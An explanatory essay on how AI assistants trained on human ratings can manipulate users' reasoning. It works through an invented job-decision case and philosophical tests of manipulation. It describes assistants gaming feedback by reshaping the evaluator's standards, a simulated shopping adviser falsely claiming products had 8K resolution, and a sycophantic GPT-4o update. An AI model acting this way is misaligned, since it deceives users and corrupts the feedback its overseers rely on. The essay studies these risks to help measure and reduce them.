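# Manipulation of a person's reasoning by AI systems: how to recognise, measure and reduce it

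## What it means to manipulate a person's reasoning

Manipulation is influence that interferes with how a person responds to reasons. Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons and evidence that they can assess, and coercion takes away their acceptable options. Manipulation does neither, though philosophers disagree about the exact test for it. This matters for AI because many people now bring personal decisions to chatbots and act on the replies. In a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it. Developers train such systems partly on people's feedback on the replies, so a system can win approval either by giving good advice or by changing how people judge the advice.

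In an invented case, Maya is deciding whether to leave a secure but dull job for one a friend has offered her at a small firm that may not last. She talks it through with an AI assistant over a few evenings. A week after she decides, she replies to a message by rating how well she decided, from one to five. Her rating becomes the assistant's score, and the developer uses such scores to train the next version.

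The assistant can earn a five by helping Maya think. It might ask how many months her savings would cover, or point out that she has never seen the small firm's accounts. She makes her decision, and a week later she believes she made it well.

The assistant can also earn a five by changing what Maya means by "well". Suppose she first thinks a good decision is one that keeps her from running out of money. Whenever she mentions money, the assistant warmly tells her that this is fear talking. Whenever she mentions relief, it treats the relief as insight. After a few evenings she thinks a good decision is one that feels right, and almost any decision meets that standard if she is in a good mood when the message arrives. The assistant doesn't have to lie, and it gets the same score whether she stays or goes. Perhaps Maya did worry too much about money, and a good friend might have told her so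 and given her a reason she could assess. The assistant instead changed her standard through steady warmth and discouragement, without giving her a reason to assess.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it ends up supporting her bad habits. Alice really is satisfied at the end, but she might have been horrified if she had foreseen this outcome when she made the request.

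### A choice, a stated preference, and the reasoning behind them

An assistant can influence a single choice without changing how the person thinks. Suppose Maya has had a bad day, and at eleven at night the assistant offers her a finished resignation letter, which she sends. In the morning she still thinks about money and risk as she did before, so she can see that sending it was a mistake.

It can also influence her stated preference, which is what she says she wants at a given moment, or shows by a click, rating or choice. The wording of a question can affect which of her reasons she thinks of, without changing the reasons themselves. If the assistant asks whether she would rather grow or stay comfortable, Maya will probably say that she wants to leave. If it asks ten minutes later whether she would rather keep her pension, she may say that she wants to stay.

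Maya's choice and her stated preference both come from her reasoning: what she believes about her situation, which considerations she counts as reasons, how heavily she weighs them, and how far she trusts her own judgement. Influence on her reasoning therefore carries over into decisions that nobody has raised yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that a man called Irving might use on a woman called Tonya. Most of them, such as nagging, guilt and exaggeration, push her towards the one thing he wants her to do. In another, Irving makes Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice. If this works, she will rely on it in later decisions too, and he will not need to nag her.

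*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, uses a related division. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might describe the forest accurately but press the person, without their noticing, towards the view that economic needs should override environmental protection, which distorts a value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express what the person still thinks, which distorts an action. Beliefs and value judgements are both part of reasoning in the sense used here, but value judgements are harder to check than a belief about the forest, which can be compared with a survey.

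Some users in the same data sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They could regret it because they still had their own sense of what they would say. Maya feels no such regret once her standards have shifted. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such harm, since transcripts seldom show what people value or go on to do. The most common severe form was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which they found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates of harmful potential were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

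### Why asking Maya does not settle it

Suppose the developer is worried and asks Maya what she really wants, giving her as long as she likes to answer. If the assistant had only hurried her into sending a letter, or used a slanted question to get a hasty answer, this would probably reveal it. But if the assistant changed how she weighs money against relief, she will judge by the new weights and sincerely report that she got what she wanted, however many times she is asked.

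Watching what Maya does has the same weakness. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains that people choose media content partly because of their existing views, that the content may change those views, and that the changed views guide the next choice. Repeated choices are therefore weak evidence of a fixed, independent preference. Similarly, a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. If Maya comes back every evening to talk about how she feels, she may always have liked such talk, or she may have come to like it on the second evening.

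The developer could instead ask her whether the assistant influenced her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that people are often wrong about this. The question itself can also prompt people to say yes.

A record of what Maya thought beforehand would help more, because it would show that her view changed, though not whether the change was bad. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural but proposes limiting large or rapid shifts that a system mainly drives, with one cap on the total shift and another on the shift at each step. However, a single good argument can change a person's mind in an evening, and a limit on rapid shifts would restrict that too. The developer needs a baseline for comparison, the judgement Maya would have reached without the influence, but nobody observed it.

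### Considered judgement

If Maya's answer on a given day cannot settle what she really thinks, we need another standard. The usual candidate is what the political philosopher John Rawls called "considered judgments", the moral judgements in which our capacities are most likely to show "without distortion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out his three conditions. The person must be capable of reaching the right decision, which includes being reasonably well informed. She must be in circumstances that allow it, and so not scared or upset. And she must want to get it right, which for Rawls rules out people who stand to gain or lose by the result.

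That last condition suits a juror better than it suits Maya, who stands to gain or lose from a decision about her own job. For personal decisions, a considered judgement is better defined more loosely, as what a person concludes after weighing reasons under conditions she would regard as good for thinking. For Maya, these might be a free weekend, a look at the firm's accounts, and a talk with somebody who has no stake in the answer.

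Rawls proposed discarding judgements that people make with hesitation, but that would be risky when judging influence, because an assistant that praises everything Maya says will also make her confident. He also held that considered judgements stay open to revision, and that even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points". So the fact that Maya now thinks differently is weak evidence against the assistant. But she could be calm, well informed and sincere and still be judging by standards that she picked up from the assistant a week earlier. Rawls's conditions don't rule this out, because they concern the circumstances in which a person judges, not how she acquired her standards.

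### How training on human ratings works

The developer cannot measure considered judgements directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what it values. Here the proxy is Maya's answer a week later. Maya is the evaluator, the person whose verdict supplies the signal. In much training the evaluator is someone other than the user, often a paid rater who never had the problem. Because Maya is also the user, anything the assistant does to her judgement also affects the signal.

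OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) plainly describes the central loop of training on ratings, and Sharma and colleagues add the step that uses a second model.

1. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, and then on examples of good answers.
2. They give the model prompts, and it writes responses.
3. People rate or compare responses. Developers commonly use these verdicts to train a second model, a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer and can then rate far more responses than people could.
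4. An algorithm adjusts the first model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Then the loop returns to step 2.

Developers now reward models for correct answers and for following written rules as well as for high ratings, but human feedback is still central.

A process like this optimises over inputs to a person. The algorithm can alter only what the model writes, and it keeps whatever writing leads to a high verdict at the other end, with a human being in between. A little notation, adapted from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, makes the consequence visible. Let m be everything the assistant writes to Maya. Her decision depends on it, and so does the outcome, o(m). So does the state of mind from which she later judges, θ(m), which takes in her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score is then

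score = R(o(m), θ(m)),

where R is the verdict that a person in state θ gives on outcome o. A designer who thinks of the rating as a measurement has in mind a θ that stays put, so that only a better outcome can raise the score. But m appears twice. Training pushes on both places at once, and harder on whichever yields more score for less change in the writing.

In feedback that Claude users submitted, Sharma and colleagues found a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline for conversations they had flagged as having moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. This may reflect a weakness in short-term ratings, or it may mean that many people like to defer.

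Asking later, as Maya's developer does, is a sensible response to part of this problem. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping advisers, with another language model playing the customer and rating the service. When the simulated customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. On this scale, a product that missed the customer's requirement counted as −1 and no purchase as 0. One adviser claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer required, though neither did. When the customer saw the outcome before rating, the value of the purchases rose during training and the adviser admitted that nothing on offer was 8K.

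The customer in that experiment wanted 8K throughout. Hindsight corrects false hopes about what will happen, but it doesn't help when the adviser has changed what the customer cares about, as in Maya's case. A longer wait can even make things worse, because a system that learns over a longer period has more chances to gradually change what a person cares about.

### Manipulation that somebody intends, and manipulation that nobody intends

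Maya's employer might give staff an AI assistant with a hidden instruction to talk them out of leaving. In that case, a person is manipulating Maya and using the AI as a tool. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) devotes much of its discussion to uses of this sort, including by criminals who trick people out of money. An investigator in such a case can look for the hidden instruction and for whoever wrote it.

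Some experiments include an intermediate case, in which a person gives the model a goal but doesn't tell it to manipulate anyone. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran studies with 10,101 participants, some of whom talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the model manipulates without being told to.

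Nobody gave Maya's assistant a covert goal, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe two ways such a system could still learn to manipulate. It may imitate manipulation in its training text, which includes novels and much of the internet. Training on approval, clicks or viewing time may also favour manipulation because manipulation can increase all three. As a possible example, the researchers note that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, perhaps because that tone fooled the people who rated them.

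For Maya's assistant, the second process might begin with chance variation in the wording of replies across thousands of conversations about jobs. Some replies happen to recast a worry about money as fear. If the people who received them give slightly higher scores a week later, the algorithm makes such replies slightly more common for everyone, and the next round of training starts from there. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it and without the model planning to change anyone's standards. A training objective has an influence incentive when changing the person raises the system's score. The incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the system may have too little data, training or capacity to learn it.

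Something milder has already happened by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT‑4o that flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI launched it. The company began to withdraw it within days. The episode shows a proxy rewarding behaviour that its designers did not want, though not that anybody's standards of judgement changed. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is close to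 how Maya's developer measures success.

Some accounts of manipulation require an intention, and on those accounts Maya's assistant may not have manipulated her, even if the effect on her was similar. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, however, apply the EU's ban on harmful manipulation even to systems that manipulate without any human intending it, and mention that a system can "game" human feedback in this way.

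Someone assessing Maya's assistant should therefore first ask whether its influence on her was manipulation. They should then ask which of her judgements should count, the earlier or the later, and how the things she read changed her conclusion. Next, they should ask whether a better score would have fixed the problem, or whether the score was sound until the assistant changed the person giving it. They should then check whether training rewards the assistant for swaying its evaluators, and whether tests on people show their reasoning changing. After that, they can ask which remedies would help and which laws and company rules apply.

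## Deciding whether an influence is manipulation

Whether somebody manipulated Maya and whether they wronged her are separate questions. A doctor might manipulate a frightened patient into a treatment that saves her life, and we can call this manipulation without condemning the doctor. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen even argues that no feature that makes an act wrong is present in every case of manipulation. The tests philosophers have proposed mostly address what manipulation is.

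Philosophers check these tests against cases. A good test should include the cases people confidently call manipulation and exclude those they confidently say aren't. In the three versions of Maya's decision that follow, a human career adviser writes the messages, so that we can set aside the puzzle of machine intentions for now. His pay depends on the rating she gives a week after deciding, and he writes whatever he expects to raise that rating.

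In one version he selects facts. He tells Maya that the small firm has doubled its staff in a year, that her friend is happy there, and that her skills are in demand. All of this is true. He has also read that the firm has just lost its largest customer, but he leaves that out. Maya takes the job.

In another version, he frightens her. He knows of nothing alarming about her current job, but every evening he asks her to picture herself at sixty, at the same desk, with her best years gone. She becomes far more afraid than her prospects warrant, and she takes the new job to escape the fear.

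In the last version, the adviser gives Maya a sound argument that she doesn't want to hear. Her savings would last four months, the firm can promise only two months' pay, and finding another job in her field takes most of a year. She has told him that she must never miss a mortgage payment. He concludes that she should stay until she has saved more. Maya resists the argument for three evenings, finds no flaw in it, and stays. The adviser would have argued the opposite if he had expected a better rating for it.

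### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

The most influential test in writing about technology treats manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe online manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The test fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and a patient who doesn't know this can't correct for it. The test also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. The selected facts count as manipulation under this test because Maya doesn't know that her adviser left anything out.

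Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She sees what he is doing, but feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds a digital case in which Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, starts to see adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

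Klenk also has an argument against the hidden-influence test that doesn't depend on intuitions about Janice or Zaire. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. Under the test, the salesman has not manipulated the buyer. Whether he manipulates then depends on how alert his customers are, and a customer who fails to notice seems partly at fault. Regulators might also conclude that they should train the public to be more alert and leave the salesman alone.

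One reply is to define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. This covers the salesman but not Janice's father, who hides nothing. Susser et al. would also reject it, because they hold that manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware. Another reply is that the manipulator hides his intention, not the influence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a teenager nagging for a new phone hides neither.

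In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think covertness is probably required. They reason that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Janice's case is a problem for this argument too, because she knows about the pressure and doesn't welcome it, but her father has left all her options open, including getting on the plane. Covertness seems to be a common feature of manipulation that often makes it worse, but not a good way to define it.

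The trickery test depends instead on what the influence puts into a person's mind. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on something less relevant to the choice. Claudia Mills suggested in 1995 that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. Maya's selected facts count as manipulation under this test because they draw her attention away from the lost customer, although she believes nothing false about the firm's staff. Her exaggerated fear also counts.

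Supporters of this test disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle and Mills say the influencer must regard the reason or feeling as faulty, while Jason Hanna argued in 2015 that it must really be faulty. So an adviser who sincerely believed that everyone in a secure job ought to be terrified would manipulate Maya by frightening her on Hanna's version, but not on Noggle's.

Either way, the test does not easily account for nagging and emotional blackmail. Suppose Maya's friend says he will stop speaking to her if she turns the job down, and means it. He hasn't tricked her, because she now has a true belief about what will happen if she refuses, and her distress suits the situation.

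Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King had a case of this sort in mind in their 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if she doesn't take a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would be awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. They count this kind of pressure, which lies between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. The blackmailing friend clearly uses pressure, but Iago can deceive Othello without it. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

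Manipulation can be defined as either trickery or pressure, roughly as Joel Rudinow did in 1978. This definition covers far more cases than trickery or pressure alone, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) also highlights a practical problem. A disclaimer might defeat a hidden influence but do nothing against an open one, so an engineer who wants to build a "non-manipulative" system still has to ask which kind of manipulation to prevent.

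### Manipulation that works through reasoning

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits imaginary cases, such as subliminal adverts that really work, much better than ordinary ones such as nagging and guilt-tripping, which give the target something to think about. Still, bypassing reason may be what trickery and pressure have in common, and it would explain why manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion.

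In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) tests the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning. He repeatedly loosens the idea and looks for a new counterexample each time. He starts with a politician who privately doubts the existence of God and quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The politician's speeches manipulate the voters without bypassing their reasoning, because they work only if the voters infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

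It might still disrupt reasoning, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill. Maya's induced fear is another example. But Gorin describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient demands a treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, and avoids saying that 90% do. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses". The doctor has exploited a weakness that was already in her mind, without disrupting her reasoning.

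Gorin gives a counterexample to the view that manipulation stops someone's reasoning from serving their own ends. That view does cover the doctor, since his patient wanted every chance of a longer life. In Gorin's example, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God life has no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. James presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques accepts them after reflection and kills himself, having reasoned consistently from his own beliefs and values.

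A defender can reply that Jacques had no good reason to die, whatever he believed, and that manipulation leads people away from what reasons really support. Gorin's final example is a person who plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To prepare, he spends the two months giving the friend sensible advice and sound arguments, but then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. The friend had good reason to trust him throughout. Yet if the friend later found the plan in a diary, it would be natural for the friend to accuse him of manipulation.

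Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate a person using only good reasons and sound arguments. A manipulator chooses reasons for their effect, and sometimes a good reason is the most effective. In 2018 he defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it damages the target's reasoning. On that definition, Maya's adviser manipulates her even with the sound argument, because he was following the rating and the argument was sound only by luck. This conclusion is harder to accept than Gorin's others. One could instead say that the liar's two-month plan was manipulative although no single piece of his advice was, and that Maya's adviser was a cynic who happened to persuade her rationally.

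Hanna and Massimo Renzo keep some damage to the target in the definition of manipulation. In the same 2015 paper, Hanna suggested that manipulation, or at least some of it, intentionally uses nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. The induced fear clearly fits this description. The selected facts are a less clear case, because stating a true and relevant fact is not obviously a nonrational means.

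Renzo's 2025 account handles them better. He defines manipulating people as intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The manipulator needs the target's capacity to respond to reasons and uses it against them. Picturing the desk at sixty frightens Maya only because she cares how her life goes. Likewise, the more conscientiously she weighs the selected facts, the more surely she reaches the conclusion the adviser wanted. If Renzo is right, thinking carefully gives limited protection against manipulation.

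The clause about wrong reasons also helps with the original case, in which an assistant warmly taught Maya to dismiss her worries about money as fear. If those worries were excessive, her new standard may be no worse than her old one, and it would be hard to say that anyone had tricked her into adopting a faulty standard. On Renzo's account the influence could still be manipulation, because she adopted the standard for the pleasant response it got, not for any reason that supports it. This stretches his wording a little, since he writes about reasons for action, not standards for judging a decision.

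A serious objection to all accounts of this kind is that "reasons" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons among others, and argues that we can't properly evaluate these accounts until their supporters say which they mean. Gorin's elderly patient, for example, had strong reason by her own values to insist on the treatment, so the doctor led her astray. But the treatment was scarce and a younger patient could have had it, so if moral reasons are the ones that count, the doctor may have moved her towards the right choice. Renzo can answer that she made it for the wrong reason, but he would still have to say what the right reason was.

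The same ambiguity affects the case of the selected facts. Maya responds faultlessly to the reasons she was given, but badly once all the reasons are considered, including those left out. A sensible standard for judging advice would be the reasons she would recognise by her own values if she knew what her adviser knew. The lost customer would then count, but this standard doesn't help when the influence has changed her values.

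### Mistakes, indifference and the case against definitions

In 2025, Noggle gave a different answer to what trickery and pressure have in common. He now argues that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, feeling or focus of attention, while pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. For example, Maya thinks she should stay in her job but gives in to her friend because she can't bear his silence.

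Cohen understandably doubts that pressure works through akrasia. If the friendship matters more to Maya than either job, giving in may be sensible and involve no mistake, but her friend still seems to have manipulated her.

Klenk's 2022 definition concerns how the influencer chooses his method. Someone aims to manipulate you if he aims to get you to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to you any reasons you may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. Janice's father meets this definition without hiding anything. So do many parents of small children, who may care a great deal about a child's reasons but choose whatever method will get the child to put on shoes. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. He first called this attitude "carelessness" but later preferred "indifference" because, as he explains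 in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word suggested lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care.

The account covers all three of Maya's cases, including the sound argument, since the adviser would have used it whether or not it revealed her reasons. Its weakness is that it is too broad. In his 2024 paper, Klenk objects that a rival view might count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. But a candidate who wears a good suit to make an impression, without caring whether the employer learns anything relevant from it, seems to meet Klenk's own two conditions.

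So many counterexamples might make us suspect that manipulation has no definition. Cohen argued this in a 2025 book, as Felicia Ackerman had in 1995. For Cohen, an influence is manipulative to the degree that it resembles clear cases, all of which suggest that someone is operating a person like a mechanism. An influence resembles them more if it exploits a psychological weakness, conceals what the influencer is doing, or has effects that the person doesn't want. No single feature is necessary, and there is no sharp boundary. This view explains rather well why each of the other tests fits some cases neatly. It is less useful in a dispute, because two assessors can agree on every feature of the adviser's messages and still disagree about whether the messages are manipulative enough to matter.

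### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Noggle's 1996 test requires an attempt, and Hanna and Renzo both require an intention. An AI assistant that sends the same messages as the adviser may have neither. Simpler software raises the same difficulty. Klenk describes tools that show different versions of a web page to different visitors and automatically adopt the one that sells most. That version may trick people or wear them down, even though nobody chose it for that reason.

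Even among people, manipulation may not need a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that a person aims to get their way and is reckless about the means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to decide whether machines manipulate. We could say that manipulation never requires any state of mind, but that makes it harder to exclude accidents, such as a very tall person who intimidates others without meaning to. If we require intention, the same message would be manipulation when it came from the adviser but not when it came from the assistant. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like".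 This cautious wording leaves open whether a rule against manipulation applies to machines. We could also trace the manipulation back to designers who took too little care to prevent it. That helps us decide who is responsible, but it seems odd that whether Maya was manipulated should depend on how careful some engineers were.

The remaining answer, Klenk's, seems the best. We can ask what a method of influence is for without assuming that anyone intends the influence. In his example, the "watch next video" button on a video site functions to keep people watching. If its function doesn't include showing them reasons, it manipulates them. Similarly, if training kept the assistant's soothing replies because they raised the score, their effect on the score explains them much as the adviser's pay explains his.

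Klenk admits that on this reading every generative AI system might turn out to be manipulative, which would make the word useless. But if the people who give the ratings check arguments and reward the sound ones, rather than whatever sounds firm, then soundness is part of why the assistant produces sound arguments.

He also suggests looking for indifference by comparing the system's reply with the one it would have given if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user. For the selected facts, the difference between the two replies is the lost customer. For the sound argument, there may be no difference. So this check could clear the argument even where Klenk's definition counts it as manipulation.

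Carroll and colleagues use a less demanding sense of "intent", in which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness. They want to separate systematic behaviour from flukes, such as a manipulative message that a system tries once at random during training. Some definitions they review depend on whether the action was at least as good as the alternatives, judged by the system's own goals and model of the world, but we can't directly observe these in a language model. Another approach is to change what the system's actions lead to and see whether its behaviour adapts. There is no agreement on how to measure intent, or on how much of it manipulation requires.

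### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues place the possible notions of manipulation by AI on four axes: intent, incentives, covertness and harm. The encyclopedia's tests mostly concern the influence itself or the state of mind behind it. The incentives axis adds how people trained the system, and the harm axis adds how things turned out for the person.

Manipulation is possible even without a training incentive. An untrained system with random settings could, by an extremely unlikely accident, write a highly manipulative message. Still, the researchers expect much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from incentives, so incentives are the axis that a developer can do most about.

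Users' reports of covert influence are unreliable, so the researchers suggest measuring covertness by how poorly people understand the system. By that measure, targeted advertising would not count as covert for Zaire, who understood it perfectly.

On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a view about which changes in a person are bad, since a program that teaches mathematics is supposed to change what its students believe. Harm is also an awkward test for manipulation, because philosophers describe cases in which manipulation helps its target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving leaves her better off by manipulating her into keeping to that decision.

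None of the four axes directly covers whether the influence gave the person reasons she could assess. If manipulation required all four, the adviser who frightened Maya would not count as manipulating her, because he did it openly. The axes work better as a list of evidence to collect than as a definition, and Carroll and colleagues don't claim to have settled on a definition.

### Where the verdicts differ

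The table applies each test to the human adviser, so that intention is not in doubt. The tests that require an intention give the same results for the AI assistant only if we accept a substitute for intention, such as the function of the assistant's replies.

| Test | Selected facts | Induced fear | Sound argument she resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | No, she can see it | No |
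| Trickery (Noggle 1996, Mills) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressure (Faden and colleagues) | No | Partly, she acts to escape a feeling | No |
| Worse deliberation by nonrational means (Hanna) | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Capacity for reasons turned against her (Renzo) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deliberate failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induced mistake (Noggle 2025) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
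| Resemblance to clear cases (Cohen) | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| All four axes together (Carroll and colleagues) | Yes, if she ends up worse off | No, it is open | No |

The sound argument is the most useful case for showing how the tests differ. Gorin and Klenk count it as manipulation because of why the adviser chose it. By the other tests it is not manipulation, mostly because Maya learned something true and acted on it. The effect on her reasoning matters more for judging whether she has a complaint about her decision. But anyone deciding whether to trust the adviser with the next client should consider how he chooses his arguments, because next time the effective message may be a frightening one.

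Renzo's test is therefore the most helpful for an individual complaint, provided that the assessor says which reasons count. With it, the assessor focuses on what Maya was trying to work out and how the messages interfered. Klenk's test, together with the incentives axis, is better for an audit of a system that talks to millions of people. Both concern what explains the system's choice of words, which an auditor can investigate without knowing each user's circumstances.

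The hidden-influence test suits decisions about what a company should disclose. Carroll and colleagues expect that more openness would reduce unwanted manipulation whether or not covertness belongs in the definition. Rule-makers may need only a working definition. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes defining manipulation as influence that doesn't respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, while accepting that no single definition covers everything.

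Developers who pay people to label manipulative replies will probably find a list of tricks and pressures easiest to use. A long list catches more manipulation but also produces more false alarms. Klenk warns that the wording of a message is often not enough to show whether it is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!", for example, can be a guilt trip or a fair complaint. He also notes that ordinary people's judgements about manipulation sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions, and that an AI system might itself change what its users regard as manipulation.

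An assessor should also avoid inferring manipulation from a choice that seems unwise. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described a range of sales practices as manipulative, and their critic Sarah Skwire replied that they had inferred this from purchases they considered irrational. She thought this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than Akerlof and Shiller. Many sensible people would think it foolish for Maya to leave a secure job for a firm that may not last, but if she does, that alone is no evidence that anybody manipulated her.

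## Deciding which of a person's judgements should count

To apply Renzo's test to Maya, an assessor has to know what her reasons are, and they changed while she was talking to the assistant. Judged by her old standard of not running out of money, the assistant led her astray, but it helped her by the standard she holds now, which is doing what feels right.

Anyone who successfully manipulates a person's reasoning also affects how that person will judge the manipulation. A customer who was tricked by a salesman may find out and object, but if he changed what she counts as a good purchase, she will probably thank him.

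### Why later approval does not settle it

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* discusses whether anyone could build an AI that reliably avoids manipulating people. A footnote in the essay points out that a brainwashed person is by definition happy about the brainwashing in hindsight. The essay therefore concludes that we should ideally judge an influence in advance.

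Later approval is still some evidence. Most people whose teachers changed them are rightly glad of it. But we would expect Maya to approve whether a good teacher or a skilful manipulator had changed her, so we can learn little from her approval about which it was. Regret is more informative, because good teachers seldom cause it and clumsy manipulators often do.

Sharma and colleagues relied on regret when they looked for conversations in which Claude had distorted someone's values. Their labelling instructions required explicit evidence that the AI had caused the change of values or the regret. Signs included a user feeling "talked into" a moral position, or adopting the AI's moral framing wholesale and later rejecting it. If the evidence was unclear, the instructions were to answer "no" or "unknown". This is a sensible way to avoid blaming an assistant for ordinary changes of mind, but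 it would not count Maya's case if she were content.

The developer could wait for the influence to wear off, and sometimes it does. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked with a language model that acted as a thinking partner, without naming any values or arguing for a side. Their priorities shifted towards personal concerns, but the shift had receded by the next task. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements, and the shifts persisted for 14 days. A rating collected a week after the decision would therefore be free of some influences but not others, and the developer couldn't tell which from the rating alone.

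### Why the earlier judgement cannot always win

If we instead always sided with the earlier Maya, who gave her view before the assistant affected it, we would count every change of mind as damage. Suppose the assistant had helped her see that she overestimates the danger of poverty because her parents went bankrupt when she was ten. She would now worry less about money, and for a good reason. Other influences also shaped her earlier standards, and nobody checked whether her parents, her friends or a bank's adverts had given her reasons for them.

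Nora Ammann, who studies how AI might change human values, argues that blocking a change can itself be a harm. She wants to protect "legitimate value change", which she ties to people's freedom to determine their own values. An example is someone who takes up an unfamiliar pursuit and gradually comes to care about it. One of her arguments, which comes from John Stuart Mill, is that people have so often been wrong about what is valuable that they should keep some room to change their minds.

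An AI system can take this room away without pushing anyone in a new direction. Ammann imagines George, who asks an assistant to help him choose a hobby. If the assistant bases every suggestion on a fixed picture of what he already values, he is less likely to come across anything that would change him. She also cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's observation that an explicit measure of a value narrows people's attention to what it captures. School grades, for instance, can crowd out curiosity. If Maya's assistant had noted "never run out of money" on the first evening and relied on it from then on, she might never have mentioned how unhappy she was at work.

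People rarely sort their values neatly into means and ends, and one of the things Maya was trying to work out may have been whether money mattered to her for its own sake. This is a problem for the possible objection that only her views about means should ever change and her ultimate values should stay fixed, which treats money as just her way of feeling safe.

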